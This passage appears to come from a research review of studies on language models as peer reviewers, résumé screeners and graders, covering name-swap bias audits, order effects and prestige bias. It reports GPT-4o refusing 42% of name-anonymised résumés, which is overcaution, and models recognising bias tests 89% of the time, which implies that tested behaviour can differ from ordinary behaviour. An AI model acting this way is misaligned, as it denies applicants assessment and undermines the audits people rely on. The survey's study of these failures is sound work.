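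The human reviewers had two advantages in this comparison. ICLR used their ratings to make its decisions, so the two were bound to correlate. Each human figure is also an average of several reviews, so it can fall between points on the scale, while each model gave a single rating in steps of two. The models' failure to separate posters from orals is therefore weak evidence that they can't recognise excellent work.

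The paper's test statistics are also consistent with a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated size. If that was the sample, GPT-5.4 would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 79% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 75% for Claude, 69% for Gemini and 92% for the human average.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez then sorted every weakness mentioned in the reviews into 14 themes. Inadequate comparison with existing methods came up more often in the models' reviews, while heavy computing requirements came up more often in the human reviews. A reviewer can ask for more comparisons in almost any machine-learning paper, so the models' criticism may partly have been a standard complaint. The study did not check whether either kind of criticism was correct.

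### Good reviews with uninformative ratings

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* that a model can write a review that looks excellent but give a rating that is nearly useless. They studied 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers later published in the journal Nature Communications. They used the version of each paper that reviewers first saw, since revisions may already have fixed the problems. GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Scout wrote reviews, and GPT-5 then scored the quality of every review, including the human ones.

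| ICLR reviewer | Quality of review, out of 7 | Average rating of accepted papers | Average rating of rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.8 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 | 8.00 | 8.03 |
| Human | 3.5 | 5.18 | 3.65 |

Qwen's reviews scored far higher than the human ones, but its ratings hardly differed between accepted and rejected papers. On the Nature Communications papers, the AI reviews again scored higher for quality, with 6.3 for GPT-5 and 5.9 for Qwen, compared with 4.6 for the human reviewers. GPT-5 was also the judge, so the scores it gave its own reviews deserve little weight. It may also have given higher scores for thoroughness, as its own ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews.

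GPT-5's ratings were too high, but they correlated with the average human rating at 0.62. In Huang and Zhou's data from the previous year, a single human reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.445 with the average of the others. GPT-5 may rank papers about as well as an extra reviewer would, though 50 papers are too few to be sure.

GPT-5 also raised about half of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found in the ICLR papers, while a typical human reviewer raised 27% of those found by the others. Most of this advantage came from GPT-5 making more criticisms, a median of 36 per review compared with 11 for people. With the same number of criticisms each, GPT-5 and the human reviewers did about equally well. GPT-5 caught 46% of the concerns classed as essential but only 12% of the minor ones.

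Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms made by human and AI reviewers of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human reviewers. The AI reviewers made more factual mistakes than those human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

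This is the best evidence so far that AI reviews can be useful, but the set-up helped the models. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average, often including small points that would not be rated important. The format also required the models to quote evidence. Journals had accepted all 82 papers in the study, so the results can't show whether the models would recognise a bad one.

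*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on weak papers by comparing human reviews with reviews written entirely by language models. It reports that the AI-written reviews gave higher scores than the human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that their scores barely rose as quality improved. The study measured quality using another human review of the same paper. This measure is noisy, but the human scores still rose clearly with it.

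### The argument against automating peer review

In May 2026, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argued in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's AI systems should not write reviews. Their argument has four steps:

1. Peer review works by combining the views of different experts, so a system that writes reviews must preserve that diversity.
2. The system must also resist authors who try to raise their scores without improving the science.
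3. Today's AI reviewers fail on both counts.
4. Conferences and journals therefore should not use them to produce reviews.

They add that even if a system passed both tests, a conference would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes and how much human oversight it is willing to give up for speed.

Baumann and colleagues tested how varied reviews were by comparing the text of all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, 21% of which Pangram's detector had labelled as fully AI-generated. They used a model that turns each review into a list of numbers, so that reviews with similar content and wording get similar lists. AI reviews of different papers were slightly more alike than other reviews were (0.486 against 0.467, where 1 means identical). The gap was much larger when the researchers had AI agents review 60 papers. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.65, and the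 phrase "if not, can you comment on" appeared in its reviews of 13% of the papers. No phrase was nearly as common in the human reviews.

These figures reflect both style and substance, because two reviews can raise different problems in the same style. Kim and colleagues' comparison of individual criticisms is more convincing. When they paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of a paper, 21% of the pairs matched, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Some of that overlap comes from the limit of five criticisms, which pushes every model toward a paper's main problems, but the limit is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, so the evidence still supports the claim that AI reviewers lack diversity.

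In reply to the objection that human reviewers are also inconsistent and biased, Baumann and colleagues argue that people's mistakes partly cancel when a conference combines their reviews, while AI reviewers share many of the same mistakes. The models' marks for the psychology assignments support this argument. The researchers also argue that future progress in AI is no reason to deploy systems that fail now.

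Baumann and colleagues also show that human ratings predicted ICLR's decisions better than the ratings in AI-generated reviews. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human rating 82% of the time and the higher average AI rating 71% of the time. This is limited evidence that humans judge papers better, because the human averages probably drew on more reviews per paper, and the people making the decisions may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. The test also measures only how well ratings match decisions, and Baumann and colleagues say that nobody has an agreed measure of a paper's quality.

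The best reply to the argument is that it counts against replacing a human panel with an AI panel, but not against adding one AI review to several human ones. Kim and colleagues found that a single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, while another human reviewer raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had made. Adding an AI review to the human ones may therefore widen the range of views that an author receives. AAAI, another AI conference, used AI reviews this way in its 2026 pilot.

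This reply holds only if the conference controls how many AI reviews each paper gets. If the AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 had been spread at random among papers with four reviews each, about one paper in five would have received at least two. A conference that provides its own AI review therefore also has to stop its human reviewers from submitting AI-generated ones.

Neither side has shown that its preferred arrangement picks better papers. Disagreement among reviewers is useful when they notice different problems, but some of it is noise, and the similarity figures don't show how much. Baumann and colleagues' demand for evaluation is easier to accept than their ban. NeurIPS has begun to act on that demand by randomly assigning its 2026 reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help.

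### Résumés with a known better candidate

Studies of résumé screening have often compared a model's judgments with those of recruiters. In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings of 736 real résumés correlated only weakly with human ratings. This correlation can't show which ratings were better.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by constructing candidates whose order they know. They start from a real job advert and use a language model to list the required and preferred qualifications. They then generate a résumé that meets exactly the requirements. Removing one to three required qualifications makes a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred ones makes a stronger candidate. If $R(c)$ is the set of relevant qualifications that candidate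 $c$ has, then $c$ is better than $c'$ whenever

$$R(c) \supset R(c')$$

The better candidate in each pair has everything relevant that the other has, and something more. The researchers showed models these pairs of résumés in random order and let them pick a candidate or decline to choose. Declining counted as an error, because one candidate was always better. The table shows results for some of the models, all released in 2025 or earlier. The ranges cover résumés written by two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

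| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Share of errors that picked the worse candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |

Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly on fewer than half of the closest pairs, mostly because it declined to choose. If a coin flip had settled every case in which a model declined, Llama 3.3 70B would have been right on about 72% of the closest pairs and GPT-5 on about 93%. Llama 3.1 8B is more worrying for applicants, since most of its errors put the weaker candidate ahead.

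A good screener should also decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. When comparing such pairs for software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99% of the time and Gemma 3 12B only 37%. Some models rated two candidates as equal and then picked one for "better formatting", although the résumés looked much the same.

When Castleman and colleagues built their pairs from real, anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%.

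These cases are easy by design. A recruiter more often has to choose between an applicant with a relevant degree and one with five more years of experience, and the definition above does not rank those two. Castleman and colleagues say that a good result on their test is necessary but not sufficient for a valid screener, so a model that fails it should not be used to screen applicants.

How well a model judges résumés also depends on whether the employer asks for a score, a pass or fail, or a comparison. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, after 15 experts had checked the intended order of the candidates' qualifications. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker candidates better than pass or fail decisions did. When the models compared two résumés, their choice depended partly on which came first. An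 employer therefore can't assume that a model that compares pairs of résumés well will do equally well at scoring them from 0 to 5.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that a model can be good at finding the better candidate and still change its decision when only the presentation of a résumé changes. The model best at finding the better candidate was Llama 3.1 8B, so the figures don't carry over to current systems, but an employer would still need to test both how well a system finds the better candidate and whether presentation changes its decisions.

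### Later job performance and later citations

No published study appears to compare language models' scores of job applicants with the applicants' later job performance. Castleman and colleagues report that earlier tests of accuracy used human ratings or past hiring decisions as the benchmark. This is a serious gap because screening is meant to predict performance.

The closest evidence concerns older job tests. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman and others, which linked managers' decisions to overrule a test's recommendations with shorter employee tenure. People can therefore be wrong when they overrule a machine, but tenure is only a rough measure of performance, and a job test is very different from a model reading a résumé. An employer could test such a model directly by scoring every applicant, hiding the scores from its recruiters and checking a year later whether they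 predicted performance. Hiring a few borderline applicants at random would help show which good candidates the usual process misses.

A few studies compare human and machine ratings of papers with later citations. In Huang and Zhou's study of 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, human review scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with citations over the next 17 months. For GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model given only titles and abstracts, the correlation was 0.24 when it rated papers one at a time and 0.38 when it rated five together.

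Human scores predicted citations partly because high scores get papers accepted, and acceptance brings readers. But the correlation was still 0.43 among accepted papers alone, so acceptance can't explain all of it. The model's group ratings also predicted citations somewhat (0.30) after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores. These ratings may reflect something the reviewers missed, but one result from 126 papers is only enough to justify further study.

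The same model was not useful for deciding which papers to accept. Of the 11,513 scored submissions, 59.5% had an average human score below the acceptance threshold, so rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time. None of the methods that Huang and Zhou tried on the full set was more accurate than that. With the simplest method, GPT-4o mini flagged only 0.5% of the papers below the threshold.

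Other studies favour the models. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) found that open-weight models' ratings correlated only weakly with reviewers' ratings but more strongly with citations over five years. However, papers with five years of citations were probably published before the models were trained, so the training data may include information about their success, which nobody judging a new paper has.

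In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, to predict citations and tested it on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue had later published. The model's headline correlation with citations was 0.78, compared with 0.49 for the original human ratings, but that was for the 1,000 most-cited papers, which nobody could have identified in advance. A better test used 218 papers that first appeared after Qwen2's training data ended. On those papers, the correlation was 0.65 for the model and 0.39 for the human ratings.

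That is an advantage at predicting citations, which the human reviewers were not trying to do. Papers on fashionable topics also tend to get more citations. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) cites work by Thelwall showing that how closely ChatGPT-4o's quality scores match citations varies substantially by field. A model trained on citations could learn to mark down a sound paper because few people work on its subject. Rasool and colleagues recommend using their score only as an optional flag for editors, who could give a rejected paper a second look.

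## Experiments that change the person and keep the work the same

If a screening model gives women lower scores than men, the women's applications may have been weaker, or the model may be biased. An identity-swap test can show whether the model is biased, because it changes only a cue about the applicant, usually the name.

Economists first used this method on employers. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under distinctively White names and others under distinctively Black ones. The résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names.

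Language models are easier to test than employers. A company would notice if it received the same résumé under 40 names, but a model queried through a program has no memory of earlier requests, so a researcher can repeat the test on the same text as often as needed.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copying the design of Kline and colleagues' experiment. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether that person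 should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, treated both applicants alike in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White name and in 443 only the Black name, so the race gap was

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, and two showed no clear gap. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, where a positive number means the model favoured White or male applicants.

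| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Three of the smallest statistically significant gaps lose their significance after a correction for the number of models tested: the race gaps of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4.1-fast, and Gemma's gender gap.

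Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias reversed between generations of models. In their account, early models reproduced the bias in their training text, developers overcorrected when they trained models to behave well, and newer methods are bringing models closer to neutral. This is plausible, but only one model represents the period before the reversal. Three of the four OpenAI models fit the explanation, moving from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 on race, but they differ in many ways besides age. Claude 3 Haiku fits less well because it has by far the largest gender gap but no race gap. If one kind of training had pushed models toward both women and Black applicants, it would probably have both gaps.

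The same gap in percentage points is also a larger relative advantage when fewer applicants are accepted. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, but employers called back so few applicants that this amounted to a 50% advantage. If a model accepts half of all applicants, the same 3.2 points is an advantage of only about 6%. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers, but this comparison is fair only if the callback rates are similar.

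### Other names, other countries

Earlier studies more often found bias against Black applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found race and gender disparities like those in older hiring software. Besides being older, the systems Wilson and Caliskan studied were retrieval systems, which search for the résumés that best match a job advert, whereas Gao and colleagues asked chat models for a decision. The direction of bias also varied among studies of chat models. Roy and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment by An and others in which several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's.

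Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup in India, tested a ranker that scores résumés by how closely their text matches the job advert. They used 100 invented candidates and five jobs, and changed cues about gender, age, place of residence, language and disability. The changes had little effect on scores or on who made the shortlist. Some results for exact rankings were borderline, but one of these came from the neutral résumés, so identity can't explain all of them. This is one of the few tests to cover age and disability, but a staffing company has an obvious interest in finding little bias.

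In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found a small preference for women when language models scored Japanese-format résumés. They had Claude rewrite 60 English résumés in the standard Japanese format, then presented each under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o had the strongest preference, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama 3.3 70B had no clear preference. Because the résumés were rewritten from English, the study shows that the preference persisted after a change of language and format, but not how the models would treat résumés written by Japanese applicants.

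Hoffstedde and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference overall. Automatically replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap, but GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the résumés because the placeholder triggered its content filter. An employer that relied on this fix without checking for refusals could lose applicants for a reason unrelated to gender or merit.

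Roy and colleagues tested for caste bias in India by putting 80 names on each résumé. The names combined men's and women's first names with surnames associated either with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, or with other groups. The four models tested (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) showed no significant difference between the two kinds of surname in either scores or shortlisting decisions. Earlier Indian evidence is mixed. They cite one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another that found no effect of caste, gender or region in interview transcripts.

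### How a test can create or hide a gap

Some of these differences between studies may come from how researchers ask models to judge people. In a 2026 study by Lukk, models judging requests for charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

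They found no reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded a gap much above 0.5 points. Black names were rated 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was too small to remain significant after the correction. These results fit Gao and colleagues' view that recent models are close to neutral, but not their finding of a one-point gap in favour of Black names for Qwen3.5-397B, which both studies tested.

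When four candidates had identical applications and different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of bias 89% of the time. Equal rankings on identical applications therefore don't show that a model would treat the same people fairly in a normal pile of applications. To test that, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed and balanced the names among applications of different quality, so that no single request looked like a test.

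A researcher could forbid ties, but a model that has to rank four identical applications then has no good reason to put any of them first, and may go by the order in which they are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that even with ties allowed, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the effect of order was larger. If a test happened to list White names first more often, the order alone would produce an apparent racial gap in the results.

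In Roy and colleagues' study, the order of the résumés mattered far more, and in the opposite direction. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time. Because this effect is so strong, researchers need to run every comparison in both orders before testing the effect of names.

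Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false effect of wording. When they rephrased the instructions, the gap between Black and White names seemed to shift by 0.32 points on the five-point scale, but in that part of the experiment the Black names were on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the shift fell to 0.01. Wording can still matter elsewhere. Vohra and Ravikiran tried only two rephrasings, both in hiring, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor prompt changes reversed the direction of the bias.

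### Averages and individual scores

A model can have no bias on average and still treat individuals differently because of their names. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest race gap in Gao and colleagues' study, gave different answers to the two applicants in 15% of pairs. Based on the published figures, it accepted only the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and only the White name in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, even though one applicant in each of these pairs lost an interview.

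Roy and colleagues found large differences in scores when only the name on a résumé changed. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same IT résumé 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy" and 55 under "Pooja Nadar", a surname they classify as Scheduled Caste or Tribe. DeepSeek gave a surgeon's résumé 70 under "Rahul Tiwari" and 30 under "Rahul Damor". Nemotron did the opposite with a legal résumé, scoring it 23 points higher under the protected-group surname. However, they picked these examples after seeing the results. They tested each résumé with 80 names, and a model's scores can vary between runs, so some scores would differ a lot even if the model ignored names.

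Hardy gave ChatGPT a story by an American third-grader (aged about 8) and changed one word in the prompt, describing the student as "White" in one version and "Black" in the other. ChatGPT scored the story 1 out of 2 and noted "several" errors when the student was described as "White", but scored it 0 and noted "numerous" errors when the student was described as "Black". Hardy presents this as racial discrimination, but there was only one output for each version.

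If ChatGPT gave this story a 0 half the time and a 1 half the time, whatever the student's race, two single runs would produce Hardy's result a quarter of the time and the reverse result equally often. Hardy's paper makes chance a more likely explanation, because in one of its experiments one or two extra spaces in a prompt led to very different text. Hardy replies, in effect, that a teacher may ask only once. That is a good reason to worry about reliability, but showing that race caused the lower score would take many runs of each version.

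In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) repeated the test on some of the newest models in this literature. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov had written all four and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model scored each combination of document and filename 152 times.

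On average, Claude and Gemini scored documents about 0.05 points lower under the name Chen than under Sergey, while GPT scored them no lower. The differences on single documents were several times larger. Gemini scored an economics exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen, but a book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude scored the exam answer 0.22 higher and an article about chess 0.28 lower. With so many repeats, chance can't explain these differences. They are still modest, and two names are too few to show whether the models reacted to ethnicity or to something else about the names.

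An audit that reports only averages can miss cases where the name on an application changes its score. An employer could truthfully say that its screener shows no average difference between groups even when such cases exist. To find them, an auditor has to run the same application many times under each name, and few of the studies described here did so.

### Informal and non-native English

Applicants and students can leave their names off their work, but the way they write is harder to hide, and it often depends on where they grew up and which languages they speak. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammatical errors, once in informal language and once in non-native phrasing. One informal maths answer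 included the phrase "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". In the grading prompt, they instructed the models to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both 2024 models, mostly followed that instruction in mathematics and programming. They did not follow it in essays, as these average penalties on a ten-point scale show.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
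|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the bias grows as marking becomes more subjective. That is probably right, but style and content are also hardest to separate in the essays. An argument full of slang may be vaguer or less persuasive than the formal version, even if it makes the same points. Many essay rubrics also give marks for style, and a teacher using one of them would want some penalty. The more worrying finding for schools is that telling the models to ignore style didn't work.

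A larger experiment with newer models suggests that fluent non-native English hurts authors much less. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One pair of versions differed in whether the writing had features typical of native or non-native academic English, and another pair differed in how confident the writing sounded. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the rewritten papers.

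The native and non-native versions got similar ratings, and the small differences varied between models. The non-native versions had a narrower vocabulary and simpler phrasing but no grammatical mistakes, whereas Jadhav and colleagues' essays had missing articles and odd verb forms. Models may penalise visible errors more than a foreign style. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in models, tasks and text length. If it's right, it matters in practice because authors can have software correct errors before submitting a paper, while students in an exam can't.

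Confidence strongly affected every model's ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this as a reward for confident rhetoric, but it may be more of a penalty for hesitation. The original papers had 1.5 hedging words (such as "may" or "appears") per 1,000 words, while the confident versions had 0.8 and the hesitant ones 13.6, so the hesitant versions were much further from the originals. That much hedging can also change what a paper claims, and the hesitant versions scored lowest on an automatic check that the content had stayed the same. Either way, authors from cultures or fields that prefer cautious wording could get lower ratings.

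### Feedback that changes with the student

Bias can also affect comments given without a score. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13). The basic prompt asked for comments that would "best address the student's needs". The researchers then added one sentence about the student, for example that the student was Black, was learning English or had a learning disability, and looked for words that became more or less common in the comments.

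When the prompt described the student as an English learner, the comments focused more on spelling, grammar and vocabulary, and used words such as "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" less often. Students with a learning disability got more encouragement and more advice to write shorter, simpler sentences. Comments for Black students had more praise, such as "powerful" and "excellent", than those for White students, and fewer words for correcting mistakes or questioning evidence. Comments for Hispanic students mentioned English and family more often. Comments for girls more often used "love" to praise something in the essay.

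All of these comments were on the same essays. A teacher might reasonably give an English learner more help with grammar, and so might a model told to address a student's needs, but a student's race is not a reason to do so. A student who gets praise instead of a question about evidence may enjoy the comments more but learn less from them, though Tan and colleagues didn't measure learning.

The researchers measured the shift by counting how often the 20 words most typical of each kind of feedback appeared. These words rose from 4.9% of the words counted to about 8.7% for English learners, and from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students. These figures probably exaggerate the shift a little, because the researchers chose the 20 words from the same feedback they measured. Describing a student as White also made the words typical of feedback for Black students slightly more common, so any mention of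 race may prompt some comment about identity.

Names alone had much weaker effects. When the prompt gave a name such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily instead of stating the student's race or gender, some of the same words became more common, but less consistently, and the changes were often hard to tell from noise. A tool that knows only a student's name is therefore less likely to give stereotyped feedback than one with access to a school's records on race, language and disability, which companies often sell as personalisation.

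In an older test by Warr, such descriptions also changed scores. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. The scores also depended on which students it had already marked in the same conversation. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat could get this effect without mentioning anyone's background.

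### Authors from famous and obscure universities

Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but some journals don't, and a reviewer who gives a paper to a language model may include the title page. Several experiments have tested how that information affects the model's review. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, each with a single invented author at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities.

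Most comparisons ended in a tie. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini gave both authors the same whole-number rating 78.5% of the time. It rated the author at the highly ranked university higher in 15.3% of comparisons and the other author higher in 6.2%. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were 25.2% and 7.4%. Results for gender were mixed, but a senior researcher usually did better than an undergraduate, and an author with 100 papers in top venues did better than one with none. A few of the models' reviews mentioned the affiliation openly, and one included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

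For some models, the researchers could also see how likely the model was to give each rating. They used this to calculate a finer score:

$$\text{soft rating} = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r \, P(r)$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability of giving the rating $r$. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of rating a paper 6 and a 30% chance of rating it 7 when the author is at MIT, and chances of 75% and 25% when the author is at a little-known university. The most likely rating is 6 both times, but the soft ratings are 6.30 and 6.25. For accepted papers, Llama 3.1 70B gave tied whole-number ratings 97% of the time, yet its soft rating was higher for the highly ranked university in 57% of comparisons and lower in 28%.

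Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues call this a hidden bias. The result shows that a tie can hide a consistent preference, but a count of wins doesn't measure its size, since a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a full point. The preference would matter most for papers close to the acceptance threshold. With QwQ 32B, 21.4% of the papers that ICLR had rejected passed the threshold when attributed to a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% when attributed to a lower-ranked one.

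Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found a similar preference in GPT-4o mini, using ten papers from the journal PNAS. They attached 40 names and four universities to each paper and ran every combination 50 times. Papers attributed to Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus got lower quality scores than the same papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The effects on recommendations to reject a paper were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The many runs make the result precise for these papers, but ten papers are too few to show how far it applies to others.

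By contrast, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of affiliation on scores for 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave an average of 7.43 with no author shown, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's averages were just as close. But these models also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, and a reviewer that gives every paper about the same score will show no group bias in any test. Without the papers' figures, both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to clear rejections and clear acceptances alike, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Alharbi also invented the obscure institutions, so they had no reputation that could affect the scores.

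Human decisions at the same conference also show a small gap. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined 10,416 borderline submissions to ICLR from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for those without an author from a top-25 institution than for those with one. Almost all of the gap was among papers with an earlier online version that revealed their authors. The study was observational, so decision-makers may have noticed real differences in quality that the scores missed. The models' preferences are easier to interpret because the papers in those experiments were identical.

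### Proxies, people and complete products

An identity-swap test changes one cue, but real applications contain many. A résumé may mention a women's college, a church group, a foreign degree or a career break, and any of these can reveal a trait the employer has tried to hide. Removing names worked well for Hoffstedde and colleagues partly because the name was the main sign of gender in the résumés they built. They cite other research in which hobbies and languages still led to bias after names were removed. Peer review has the same problem. Before Howell and colleagues disguised the ten papers in their study, GPT-4o mini could identify who had written six of them.

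Names are also an imperfect stand-in for race. They also suggest class, age and immigrant background, and a model may not associate a name with the group the researchers intended. A small effect could therefore mean that the model is fair or that it didn't make the intended association. Equal treatment of identical résumés also doesn't show whether an employer's criteria are fair. If a screener marks applicants down for career breaks, swapping a man's name for a woman's won't reveal that penalty, even if far more women than men have taken such breaks.

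Most of these experiments also measure only the model's answer. A recruiter may overrule it, though people sometimes follow biased advice. The model is usually one part of a larger system. A commercial product may also extract skills from a résumé, transcribe an interview, apply the employer's own rules and hide everyone below a cut-off, and bias can enter at any of these steps. D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue alleges a problem that begins with speech recognition, and testing names on written résumés would not detect it.

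The way a document reaches the model can change how an author's name affects the score. In a small follow-up, Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score the economics exam answer under a neutral filename and under one that named Claude as the author. The Claude label raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Popov uploaded the document as a file through a different set-up. An employer checking how its own system treats people would therefore have to send paired applications through the whole system, from the upload page to the shortlist.

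## Tests of whether people can raise their scores without better work

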